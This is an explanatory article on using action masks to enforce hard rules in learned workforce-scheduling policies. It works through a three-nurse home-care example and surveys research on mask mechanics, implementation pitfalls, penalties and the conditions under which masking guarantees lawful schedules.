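# Action masking for hard rules in learned workforce scheduling: how it works and how far its guarantees hold

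## Scheduling people with a learned policy

Workforce scheduling means deciding which worker does which job, and when. Hospitals have to fill shifts, bus garages have to schedule drivers, and home-care agencies have to schedule nurses who drive between patients. Planners have long done this by hand or with optimization software. More recently, researchers have tried learned scheduling policies, which are programs, usually neural networks, that pick the next assignment based on the current situation. They learn by practicing on many simulated cases rather than following hand-written instructions.

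Practice alone does not prevent a learned scheduling program from assigning a nurse who lacks the right training or has already worked the legal maximum hours. Designers therefore often add an action mask, which removes forbidden assignments from the program's choices before it picks one. Whether the mask guarantees a lawful schedule depends heavily on the kind of rule and on how the program builds the schedule.

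### One assignment at a time

Take a small home-care agency with three nurses on duty and three visits to fill.

| Nurse | Skills | Hours left this week |
|---|---|---|
| A | wound care | 6 |
| B | wound care, medication | 2 |
| C | medication | 8 |

| Visit | Skills needed | Hours, including travel |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | wound care | 1 |
| V2 | medication | 2 |
| V3 | wound care and medication | 2 |

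The agency also does not allow nurses to travel more than 30 minutes to a visit. Of the nine possible pairings of nurse and visit, only nurse B with visit V2 exceeds that limit.

A learned policy fills these visits one at a time. At each step, the program receives the *state*, which lists the open visits and each nurse's skills, location and remaining hours. An *action* assigns one nurse to one visit, such as A to V1. There are nine possible actions at the start. After A is assigned to V1, that visit is no longer open, A has 5 hours left, and six possible actions remain. Each action receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The agency might give ten points for each visit filled and subtract one for every five minutes of driving. The *policy* maps states to actions, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts it by trial and error until it collects high total rewards. *NurseSchedRL* (2025)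 treats nurse-to-patient assignment as a sequential problem of this kind.

Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, give the standard formal version, which goes by the name of a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function and a transition function T(s′ | a, s), the probability that doing a in state s leads to state s′. That probability can be 1, as when an hour's visit takes an hour off A's total, or it can reflect chance, as when new patients may or may not call. The policy π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training looks for network weights that make the expected value of

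J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The procedure alternates between two jobs. The current network plays out whole schedules in a simulator, and an algorithm then shifts the weights so that choices which led to high totals become more probable.

J contains rewards and nothing else. If sending an unqualified nurse earns ten points and costs none, training pushes the network toward doing it.

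### Solvers and heuristics

The established alternative treats the schedule as one problem and solves it whole. Integer programming is the main method. For the agency above it would use nine variables, one for each pair, with the value 1 if that nurse gets that visit and 0 if not. The requirement that somebody makes visit V1 becomes an equation:

x(A,V1) + x(B,V1) + x(C,V1) = 1

B's two remaining hours become an inequality:

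1·x(B,V1) + 2·x(B,V2) + 2·x(B,V3) ≤ 2

A solver then searches for the best values that satisfy every constraint. Given enough time, it proves either that its answer is the best possible or that no answer exists.

An exact solver can be very fast on problems of moderate size. In *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation*, Kieu, Do and To (2026) ran the commercial solver Gurobi on 48 synthetic home-care problems with 30 or 40 patients, four or five services per patient, and 10 to 25 caregivers. The median time was 0.08 seconds. Gurobi found the optimum in 42 cases and proved that the other six had no solution, which can save a manager from searching for one. Their model does not plan travel routes, and adding them would make the problem much harder.

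Where exact solving takes too long, planners turn to heuristics, which find good schedules quickly but don't prove how good they are. Öztürkoğlu, Özsakallı and Qadri (2024), in *A Decision Support System for daily scheduling and routing*, used one for home-care rounds with a lunch break. It reached nearly all the known optima for 30 patients in about 12 seconds on average, and took up to 54 seconds for 100 patients. Exact methods can still work for routing, however. *Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* (2024) reports optimal solutions, within reasonable computing times, for every instance in a case study with data from a large US agency.

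For a monthly roster, none of this is a bottleneck. In *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen (2025) built a model with roughly 400,000 variables and a million constraints, and a free solver on a laptop produced each hospital roster in under nine minutes. They note that the job is done once a month and is not time-critical. One cardiology department already uses the system every day. Adoption seems to be the more common obstacle, since they report that physicians in most hospitals still draw up the rosters by hand.

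### Requests that will not wait

The case for a learned policy is stronger when requests arrive during the day and each needs an immediate answer. *Dynamically accepting and scheduling patients for home healthcare* describes an agency that must set a patient's visit times as soon as the patient applies, without knowing who will apply next. In *From Operations to Elderly Care Outcomes*, Farhang Pazhooh and Parvaresh (2026) review 30 studies and find that home-care planning research has moved from fixed plans toward dynamic ones like this. A solver starts afresh on every new problem, but Stappert and colleagues argue that a trained policy reuses what it learned from earlier problems of the same type and can be trained on uncertain demand and delays.

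*Improving After-sales Service* (Mao, Schrotenboer and colleagues, 2025) tests a learned policy for scheduling field engineers who maintain equipment such as medical scanners. A customer phones and names three convenient half-days, and the company must commit to a slot during the call. The system combined a trained network with a short simulation of possible futures for each promising slot. It took 0.7 to 1.0 seconds per decision, compared with about 2 seconds for a planning method without a learned policy, and had the lowest total cost in all six test settings.

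Two seconds is also quick enough for a phone call, so the learned system's advantage there was quality, and much of that came from the simulation. The network alone answered almost instantly, but its costs were higher than the slower planning method's in five of the six settings. Training for each setting also took 40 rounds of roughly three to four and a half hours each, or five to seven and a half days in total.

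A scheduler can make fast decisions without a neural network. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Real-time Assignment of Extraboard Transit Operators*, Song, Shalaby and Bodur (2026) studied reserve bus drivers, whom a garage sends out when a colleague fails to appear. They modeled the task as a Markov decision process but used a small integer program to make each choice, based on estimates of future value that take about 42 minutes to compute beforehand. The program made 99% of decisions in less than 0.1 seconds and the slowest in under 5 seconds, well within the garage's 15-minute interval between decisions. With 14 reserve drivers, the method covered an average of 63.6 hours of open work a day, compared with 62.2 for a simple greedy rule.

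The two approaches can also be combined. Nakao, Hiromori and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Nursing Care Taxi Dispatch Leveraging Integer Linear Programming Solvers*, used a solver to compute routes for care-home transport in advance and trained a network to imitate them, so the slow computation was finished before the working day began. An employer should therefore have a more specific reason than speed for choosing a learned policy, such as a problem with too many routes and possible futures for a solver to solve in time.

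### Hard and soft rules

A hard rule is one that no issued schedule may break, whatever the gain. A soft rule is a preference that a schedule may break, but with a penalty in the objective.

*Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) sets out four hard rules and seven soft ones for the competition held that year. The competition also supplied a separate program to check finished rosters. The sample output shows a roster with no hard-rule violations and a total soft-rule penalty of 1,695, so it is valid but not especially good. A single hard violation would have made it invalid, however low its penalty.

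The same rule can appear in both hard and soft forms. In the hospital model of Meier and colleagues, a department can require 24 hours of rest between two night duties and merely prefer 48 or 72. It can also require a minimum number of physicians on a ward and prefer a higher number. Even the duty to staff a shift may be soft. *A branch-and-price approach for the nurse rostering problem with multiple units* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2023) penalizes each missing nurse, whereas minimum staffing in the competition is hard. Somebody has to decide whether a rule is hard, and staffing levels can force that decision. The cardiology department that uses Meier's system is so short of physicians that its model lets any duty go unfilled if necessary, and an average of about 15 duties a month went unfilled over four test months.

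Raising a penalty does not turn a soft rule into a hard one. Kieu and colleagues compared a weighted score with a strict order of priorities, in which continuity of care came first, overtime second and the match between caregiver and service last. With the published weights, the weighted score matched the strict result on none of the 48 test problems. With the weights on continuity and overtime eight times as high, it matched on 25. On the other 23, the optimizer still sacrificed some of a higher priority to improve a lower one.

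### Four forms of rule

Rules also differ in what a scheduler must look at to check them.

A pair rule depends only on one worker and one job, not on the rest of the schedule. For example, Nurse A is not allowed to take V2 because A has no medication training. A planner can write out all such rules in advance as a yes-or-no table.

A threshold compares a number with a limit. Examples are the 30-minute travel limit and the time window in the model Öztürkoğlu and colleagues use, which sets the earliest and latest start of each patient's visit. The number may depend on traffic or on where the nurse is coming from, so a table written in the morning can be wrong by noon.

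Running totals, such as weekly hours, rest since the last shift and nights in a row, depend on what the worker has already done. C can take V2 with 8 hours left but not with 1. Checking these totals requires an up-to-date history for each person.

A cover duty requires staff to be assigned. For example, someone must make each visit, or at least two nurses must be on the ward. Skill, travel and hours rules only forbid certain assignments, so an empty schedule satisfies all of them even though no patient gets a visit.

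The competition's eleven rules sort as follows. The weights are the cost of each breach.

| Form | Hard rules | Soft rules (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair rule | A nurse must have the skill that the shift calls for | Avoid shifts a nurse has asked not to work (10) |
| Threshold | None | None |
| Running total | At most one shift a day; no forbidden sequence of shifts on consecutive days | Limits on consecutive shifts of one type (15), consecutive working days (30), consecutive days off (30), total shifts (20) and weekends worked (30); both days of a weekend or neither, for some nurses (30) |
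| Cover duty | Minimum number of nurses for each shift and skill | Preferred number of nurses for each shift and skill (30) |

The threshold row is empty because the model does not include travel. Running totals fill most of the table. Solvers receive one week at a time, so Ceschia and colleagues supply a history file that records each nurse's last shift, current run of working days or days off, and totals so far. The limits on total shifts and weekends apply only at the end of the four or eight weeks. Some totals have a minimum as well as a maximum, and a minimum, like a cover duty, cannot be met by prohibitions alone.

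In the three-nurse agency, every rule is hard and all four forms are present. Of the 27 ways to assign the three visits, only sending A to V1, B to V3 and C to V2 breaks no rule. A has wound care and uses 1 of 6 hours, B has both skills and uses both remaining hours, and C has medication and uses 2 of 8 hours. All three trips are within 30 minutes, and every patient gets a visit. V3 needs both skills, so B must take it, and that uses up B's time. That leaves A as the only nurse with wound care for V1 and C as the only one with medication for V2.

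## How an action mask works, and what the policy does without it

To choose an assignment, a policy network gives every action on a fixed list a raw score, called a *logit*. The program turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw one action at random. An action mask is a list of yes-or-no values, one for each action, that the program applies before it calculates the probabilities.

In the three-nurse agency, the list has ten entries. Nine pair a nurse with a visit, and the tenth, the *idle action*, assigns nobody at this step.

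### From rules to probabilities

At each step the program checks all ten actions against the rules, using the current records. At the start of the day, five pass. The last two columns show the probabilities when the network gives every action the same logit, as an untrained network roughly does.

| Action | Result of the check | Mask | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
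| A to V1 | passes | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A to V2 | A has no medication training | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| A to V3 | A has no medication training | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| B to V1 | passes | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B to V2 | trip is over 30 minutes | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| B to V3 | passes | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C to V1 | C has no wound-care training | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| C to V2 | passes | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C to V3 | C has no wound-care training | no | 0.1 | 0 |
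| Idle | passes | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |

To apply the mask, the program overwrites the logit of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000. It then applies the *softmax* function, which gives action a the probability

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀)]

where z_a is the logit of action a. The exponential of −100,000,000 is so close to zero that a computer stores it as zero. The forbidden actions therefore get no probability and add nothing to the sum, and the five allowed actions share the whole.

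The program draws one of the five allowed actions, updates the records and computes a new mask. If it draws A to V1, all three pairings with V1 become forbidden because V1 is now assigned. Only B to V3, C to V2 and idle remain, each with a probability of one third. The network still produces ten logits, so the mask also lets it handle a shrinking set of choices with a fixed number of outputs.

The mask works however strongly the network favors a forbidden action. Suppose C to V3 had a logit of 5 and every other action had a logit of 0. Without a mask, the program would choose C to V3 about 94% of the time. With the mask, it never does, and each of the five allowed actions has a probability of 0.2, as before. The odds between any two allowed actions stay the same because the mask does not change their logits.

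Each check covers only the current step. Assigning B to V1 passes, even though it would use up time that B needs for V3, a visit nobody else can make.

### The update

After drawing an action, a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the network according to the rewards that follow. The simplest version multiplies the total of those rewards by the gradient of the action's log-probability. With softmax, the gradient with respect to the logit of action j is 1 − π_j if j was the chosen action and −π_j otherwise, where π_j is the probability of action j.

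Suppose the program draws A to V1, with all logits equal:

| Logit | Gradient without mask | Gradient with mask |
|---|---|---|
| A to V1 (chosen) | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Each of the other four allowed actions | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Each of the five forbidden actions | −0.1 | 0 |

If the reward is positive, both versions raise the logit of A to V1 and lower the logits of other actions. The masked version lowers only the logits of the other allowed actions and leaves the forbidden ones unchanged. Without a mask, half of the first draws will also be forbidden actions.

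Masking was already common in game-playing systems when Huang and Ontañón (2020) examined it in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, but they noted that earlier papers usually gave it only a few sentences. It was not obvious that the standard update was still valid when something outside the network changed the probabilities. They proved that the masked gradient is the true policy gradient of the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, which is all the policy gradient theorem requires.

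The result means that training with a mask improves the policy the program will use, as long as the mask stays on. It doesn't show that the mask contains the right rules, or that the network would follow them without the mask.

### Masks for methods that estimate values

Some algorithms do not learn probabilities. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Masking the choice is simple, since the program takes the highest estimate among the allowed actions. The mask must also appear in the target that the estimates learn from:

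r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over the actions a′ allowed in s′

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount from the previous section. If the maximum runs over all actions, the estimates include rewards that the program can never collect.

*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with two states. In the first state, the actions Stay and Go each give a reward of ½. Go leads to the second state, where Up gives a reward of 1 and Down gives 0, and both lead back to the first. Down is always available, but Up is available only with probability p. A learner that ignores availability in its estimates always chooses Go. When p is 0.2, its average reward is 0.35 per step, compared with 0.5 for always choosing Stay. Masking the learner's actions when it chooses cannot fix this, because Go is allowed.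 The equivalent in home care would be to keep a nurse free all afternoon for an evening visit that the rules rarely let that nurse make.

Boutilier and colleagues show that Q-learning is sound when the target uses only the available actions. They assume that some action is always available and that availability depends only on the current state. The agency must therefore include each nurse's remaining hours in the state.

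Neural networks complicate this because their estimates for different states share weights. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) gives a two-state case in which the masked maximum makes the estimates diverge, although ordinary Q-learning would be stable. But dropping the mask from the target can keep the estimates from reaching the correct solution.

### Coding faults that defeat a mask

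Some faults in the code can make a correct mask useless, and several of them produce no error message.

The simplest failure occurs when no action is allowed. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so if the program overwrites all ten with −100,000,000, each forbidden action gets a probability of 0.1. The program then draws one without reporting an error. Some code instead subtracts a large number from the forbidden logits. When every action is forbidden, this gives the same probabilities as no mask, apart from rounding. True minus infinity is safer here, because softmax then divides zero by zero and the result is visibly not a number (NaN).

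The program should therefore test for an empty mask before it applies softmax. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends adding an action that does nothing, so that at least one choice is always legal. This is usually harmless in a game, but an agency that must visit every patient may not be free to do nothing.

The replacement number can also be not negative enough. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses −20 in one of its training formulas, because minus infinity would make the formula infinite. That is reasonable in the formula but a poor choice for drawing actions. If the allowed logits are near 0, each forbidden action gets a probability of less than one in a billion. But if training pushes the allowed logits down close to −20, forbidden actions become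 about as likely as allowed ones.

Another mistake is to use one mask when drawing an action and a different one, or none, when updating the network. This matters most in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training algorithm that most studies of masking use. PPO divides an action's probability under the updated network by its probability when it was drawn. Before any update, this ratio should be exactly 1. PPO also limits how far the ratio can usefully move, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2.

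In the agency example, the program draws the action of assigning A to V1 with a masked probability of 0.2. If the update then computes the probability without the mask, it gets 0.1, and the ratio is 0.5 although the network has not changed. If the assignment turned out badly, the update makes no correction, because the ratio is already below the lower limit.

To prevent this, the program should save the mask with each step. Recomputing it later is risky because the records may have changed. By then visit V1 has been assigned, and a fresh mask would give zero probability to the action the program took.

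Splitting an action into parts causes a subtler problem. A network for a large agency might score nurses and visits separately, because a list of every pair would be very long. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) split actions in a similar way for a small strategy game where a player gives orders to units on a map, which reduced about 50 million possible orders to a few hundred scores.

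If each part of an action has its own independent mask, the program can draw forbidden combinations. The nurse mask allows nurse A because A can take visit V1, and the visit mask allows visit V2 because nurse C can take it. The program can then draw the forbidden pair of A and V2. In one of their designs, Huang and colleagues drew the unit first and then got a mask for that unit from the game. A scheduler can likewise draw the nurse first and then compute a mask over the visits for that nurse.

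### Masks and penalties in a small game

Huang and Ontañón used the same strategy game in their 2020 paper to test the effects of masking. The task was to gather resources, with one point for each load a worker harvested and another for each load it returned to base. A game lasted at most 200 steps. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps with PPO and averaged the results over four random seeds.

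The experiments used four map sizes because larger maps contain many more invalid choices. An agent had to name the location of the unit it wanted to move, and usually only two locations held a unit it could use. A random guess therefore had a 2 in 16 chance of picking a usable unit on the smallest map and a 2 in 576 chance, or about 0.3%, on the largest.

They compared a mask with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point for each invalid action. They also tried what they call naive masking, which applies the mask when drawing actions but leaves it out of the update, and they trained agents with a mask and tested them without it. The table gives average points per game, and its last column counts how often the agents tested without their mask chose an invalid location.

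| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Naive masking | Mask removed after training | Invalid locations chosen per game, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, where the policy scored the full 40 points with a penalty of 0.01 but none with a penalty of 1. On the larger maps, it scored at most one point, whatever the penalty.

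Most of the penalized agents made almost no invalid choices by the end of training. On the 10 × 10 map, for example, all three agents with a penalty above zero averaged 0.00 invalid choices, but none gathered more than half a point, because they had learned to avoid invalid actions without learning the job. A scheduler could also avoid violations by leaving every visit unfilled, so a low violation count means little without a count of the work done.

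Naive masking scored well, and on the smallest map it beat correct masking because its agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking, and its policy changed far more sharply from one update to the next.

The agents still gathered some resources after their mask was removed, which Huang and Ontañón count in favor of masking. For a hard rule, the number of invalid choices, shown in the last column, matters more. On the three larger maps, these agents chose an invalid location 129 to 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

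This was a single simple task, and the mask covered only which unit to move and which unit to attack. An agent could still give a valid unit an impossible order, such as a move in a blocked direction. The paper does not report how often that happened under the mask, so a score of 40 is not evidence that every action was valid.

In the 2021 follow-up, Huang and colleagues compared an incomplete mask with a full one in the complete game. The incomplete mask, which covered the type of order but not details such as the direction of a move, made little difference to performance. The full mask improved it considerably.

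### Learning the rule or obeying the filter

The masked update does not adjust the logit of a forbidden action. A network can therefore keep giving high scores to actions that break a rule, and training will not correct them.

Zabounidis and colleagues measured this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, as well as in a simpler version of it and a small game of corridors and doors. Some actions in these games are essential but rarely possible. In Craftax, for example, "descend" works only on a staircase, and an agent that never uses it cannot reach the deeper floors.

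Early in training with a mask, the network assigned "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 before masking in places where it was forbidden, and only the mask prevented that action. The network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the logits, had a correlation of about 0.8 between states where an action was allowed and states where it was not, so the network represented the two kinds of state similarly.

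Removing the true mask sharply reduced performance. With the strongest type of network, the average score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 in Craftax and from 1.0 to 0.3 in the corridor game. These agents had learned which allowed action to prefer, but relied on the mask to determine which actions were allowed.

#### Why training without a mask can fail too

Without a mask, a policy has to learn the rules by trial and error, and Zabounidis and colleagues found a reason why this often works poorly. Suppose the agency adds an action that calls in a temporary nurse, allowed only when no staff nurse is free. An unmasked policy tries it on ordinary days, the simulator rejects it, and each failure lowers the action's logit. The same weights produce the logit for days of real shortage, so the action becomes unlikely on those days too, before the policy has ever encountered one.

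Their theorem covers an action that is forbidden in every state visited so far but allowed in some state s* that the policy has yet to reach. It has two conditions:

- In every visited state, the forbidden action is worse than the best allowed action by some margin.
- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states. In symbols, φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0, where φ(s) is the list of features for state s. The weight c(s) is the action's current probability times the amount by which its value falls short of the average in that state.

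If both hold throughout training, then after T updates

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K adds up how far each of the T updates has pushed down the action's logit at s*. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or about 0.023. Once K reaches 5, it can be no higher than 0.00016. A common remedy is to reward the policy for keeping its choices varied, which puts a floor under the probability but does not stop the decline.

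The proof assumes that the features stay fixed and that each logit is a weighted sum of them. In a real network the features change during training, so the effect also has to be tested by experiment. In Craftax without a mask, the probability of "descend" on a staircase dropped from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agent eventually recovered and finished with a score of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked agent, so the lack of a mask mainly slowed training.

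The first condition does not hold automatically in scheduling. In Craftax, a forbidden action has no effect and earns no reward. But if a scheduling simulator rewards visits by unqualified nurses, the forbidden action may be the best one available, and the theorem no longer applies.

#### Replacing the true mask with a learned one

To train the network to recognize the rules, Zabounidis and colleagues added a classifier that predicts from the network's internal features whether each action is allowed. The true mask provided the training labels and continued to filter the actions. The correlation between features in allowed and forbidden states fell to about 0.4. At test time, they could replace the true mask with a *learned mask* made from the classifier's predictions.

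In Craftax, the agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the learned mask, a drop of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the agent that trained without any mask.

How the classifier was trained also made a large difference. The version that scored 43.2 gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behavior. A version that weighted all actions equally scored 21.2.

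These scores are weak evidence of how often the agent broke a rule. The classifier was right 99% of the time. If that figure applies to each action separately and the errors are independent, a mask with 43 entries contains at least one wrong entry at about one step in three. A forbidden action that gets past the mask only wastes a turn in the game, but in home care it would send a nurse without the right training to a patient.

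An employer rarely has a reason to accept that risk for skills or working hours. The classifier needs the true mask for training, and if the agency can check a nurse's qualifications during training, it can also check them when it issues the schedule. Learned masks make more sense when the check is slow or unavailable. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of building design, where checking whether a single change is permissible may require a long simulation. They argue that penalties are a poor way to learn such a mask, because penalties mix a fixed yes-or-no answer with a noisy reward.

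#### Training the network on forbidden actions

Another way to teach the network is to change the update. With naive masking, each forbidden logit receives a gradient. In the agency example, that gradient is −0.1 times the reward, instead of 0. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* proves that the naive and masked gradients differ only by a term for the forbidden actions, and argues that the naive gradient is valid because it trains the masked and unmasked policies together. The paper also proposes a version that draws actions with the mask but explicitly optimizes the unmasked policy. The algorithm then has to account for the deliberate mismatch between drawing and updating.

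Doherty, Beghelli and Toni (2026), in *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation*, trained a policy to assign routes and frequencies to data traffic in optical networks, where often only 1% to 5% of actions are allowed. On two large networks, training with ordinary masking never converged, and the policy turned away several times as much traffic as a simple heuristic. Training worked when they drew actions with the mask but updated the unmasked policy, and the resulting policy could carry 3% to 4% more traffic than the heuristic.

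It worked only with extra safeguards. As the unmasked policy drifts toward forbidden actions, which it can do, the ratio that PPO relies on shrinks toward zero. Doherty and colleagues therefore add a loss of −log μ, where μ is the total probability that the unmasked network gives to allowed actions. In the agency example, μ starts at 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, but if μ fell to 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. They also give less weight to steps where μ is very low. Without that weighting, training on one of the networks improved at first and then collapsed.

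Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, propose a similar loss for factory scheduling, where each job must pass through several machines in a set order. They add up the probabilities that the network gives to forbidden actions and multiply the sum by an adjustable weight λ:

L = λ · [π(a₁ | s) + π(a₂ | s) + …], over all forbidden actions in state s

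For the untrained network in the agency example, this comes to 0.5λ. The program has to use the unmasked probabilities because the masked ones always sum to zero, which leaves no signal to learn from. Lassoued and colleagues intend the loss for permanent rules, such as the order of operations. They keep an external mask for machine breakdowns, since a breakdown is an outside event and there is no benefit in training the network to imitate it.

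They expect the network to depend less on a mask over time, but they don't test this. Their experiment compares an agent trained with a mask to one trained without it. When the unmasked agent made a forbidden choice, the simulator replaced it with a random allowed one. The masked agent learned more steadily and earned more reward. The paper gives no separate result for the new loss.

Even if the loss works as intended, it makes forbidden actions unlikely rather than impossible. Suppose it brings their total probability down to 0.1%. An agency that makes 1,000 assignments a week without a mask would still break a rule about once a week.

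## What masking guarantees, and how other methods differ

An external mask makes a forbidden action impossible at the step where the program applies it. An employer also needs the hard rule to hold in the finished schedule and during the working day that follows. Papers often extend the guarantee from the step to the schedule in a single sentence. In *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines*, Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025) trained programs to assign tasks and resources to workstations, and they write that the masking function "guarantees constraint satisfaction". Their model limits how many tasks a workstation can handle at once and sets deadlines. Forbidding assignments is enough to keep a workstation within its capacity, but meeting a deadline also requires the task to start in time.

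### Five conditions

The guarantee is really an argument that rests on five conditions:

1. Complete rule: the mask expresses the whole rule.
2. True records: the data that the mask reads are correct.
3. Step checks that suffice: if every step passes its check, the whole schedule is lawful.
4. An allowed action always left: the program never reaches a step where the mask forbids everything.
5. Execution as checked: what people do is what the program checked.

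If all five conditions hold, no schedule breaks the rule. None of them involves the policy, so this is true however badly the policy was trained.

Each condition can fail in the three-nurse agency. The mask may check that B has medication training but not that the certificate is still valid. B may have worked an extra shift that nobody has entered. Sending B to V1 passes the mask's check but leaves nobody for V3. By the afternoon every nurse may be out of hours, and if the program has no idle action, the mask then forbids every action. Two nurses may swap visits by phone after the agency has issued the schedule.

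Whether checking each step is enough to enforce a rule depends on the form of the rule. It is always enough for a rule about individual pairings, because a schedule can break such a rule only through an unlawful pairing. It is usually not enough for a duty to cover visits, since a program can pass every check and still leave a visit unfilled. For a rule about a running total, a proof is needed that the step checks are enough.

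### A proof for weekly hours

In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) prove such a result for a mobile-phone network. Each base station has an energy budget for the whole run, and each user has a limited number of handovers, or switches from one station to another. The mask turns a station off when its remaining energy is less than it needs for one more time slot. A user with no handovers left can request only the station that served them last.

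The same argument works for a nurse's weekly hours. Let H be the limit, R(t) the hours left before step t, and d the length of a visit. The mask allows the visit only if d ≤ R(t). The claim is that R(t) never falls below zero, and the proof is by induction:

- At the start, R(0) = H, which is not negative.
- Suppose R(t) ≥ 0. If the nurse gets no visit at step t, then R(t+1) = R(t). If the nurse gets a visit, the mask has ensured that d ≤ R(t), so R(t+1) = R(t) − d ≥ 0.

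The hours assigned over the week are H minus whatever is left at the end, so they cannot exceed H. Here is the argument for nurse A, who has 6 hours, with a policy that always wants to assign the next visit:

| Step | Hours left | Visit the policy wants | Mask | Hours left afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 hours | yes | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 hours | yes | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 hours | no | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 hour | yes | 0 |

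Jeong and colleagues state that their result holds for any trained policy and any course of events. In their model, two of the conditions hold by construction. A station can always switch off and a user can always stay put, so at least one action is always allowed. Each time slot also uses a fixed amount of energy, so the amount used matches the amount checked. A home visit, however, can overrun. If the 3-hour visit in the table takes 4 hours, A has no hours left after step 2, but the program still records one and assigns A the last visit. A then works 7 hours, even though every check passed.

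### Verified actions and worst cases

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods with hard guarantees, gives a more general version. Its function φ(s, a) equals 1 if a check has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. An action passes the check only if every state it could lead to breaks no rule and offers at least one action that also passes. The last state of a schedule only has to break no rule.

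If a schedule starts in a state with a verified action, the program can take that action and reach a lawful state that also has one, and so on to the end. This is again a proof by induction, but the definition of φ now covers two of the five conditions: step checks suffice, and an allowed action is always left. If the agency treats cover as a hard rule, φ rejects assigning B to V1 because no later choice can fill V3. The drawback is that the check has to account for everything that could follow.

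Checking "every state it could lead to" also requires a model that covers all relevant real behavior. The model can be simpler than reality, but it must include the worst case. Suppose nurse C has 8 hours, and visits planned for 2 hours can take up to 3. If the agency fixes the week's schedule in advance, a check using planned durations would allow C four visits, while one using the worst case would allow only two. A worst-case check never allows an unsafe action, though it may forbid some that would have been safe.

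Krasowski and colleagues say that the approach does not apply where no such model exists. They also require the program to observe the state correctly, within known error bounds. In practice, researchers often claim a weaker guarantee. Work on automated driving, for example, tends to exclude unavoidable violations caused by other road users from the guarantee.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A lawful schedule can still be a bad one. Jeong and colleagues tested eight learned methods and two simple rules, all with the same mask, so none of them exceeded a budget. Their results still varied widely:

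| Measure | Worst method | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Time slots with no station switched on | 40.0% | 4.6% |
| Total data rate (gigabits per second) | 5.05 | 7.75 |
| Fairness between users (1 means equal service) | 0.849 | 0.988 |

The energy budget could run each station 60% of the time. One of the simple rules connected each user to the strongest station without regard to the budget. It used up the energy early, and the whole network was off 40% of the time. A home-care agency could likewise use up its nurses' hours by Thursday without breaking the hours rule.

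A mask can also force a program to act, though not necessarily to do the job that is needed. *Planning or Learning* (2026) describes a maintenance scheduler whose mask removes the idle action whenever a working bearing has less than 25% of its estimated life left. The program must then maintain a bearing, but it can choose which one, so it could service a sound bearing while the worn one fails.

### Penalties

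The simplest alternative to a mask subtracts points for each violation. With a weight w, the program maximizes

total reward − w × total violation

Suppose a visit by an unqualified nurse earns the agency's policy 10 points. With a penalty of 8, the net reward is 2, so training still favors the violation. With a penalty of 12, the net reward is -2, so training discourages the violation, but a softmax policy still gives it some probability. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking for language models that play chess, notes that only an infinite penalty is equivalent to a hard mask.

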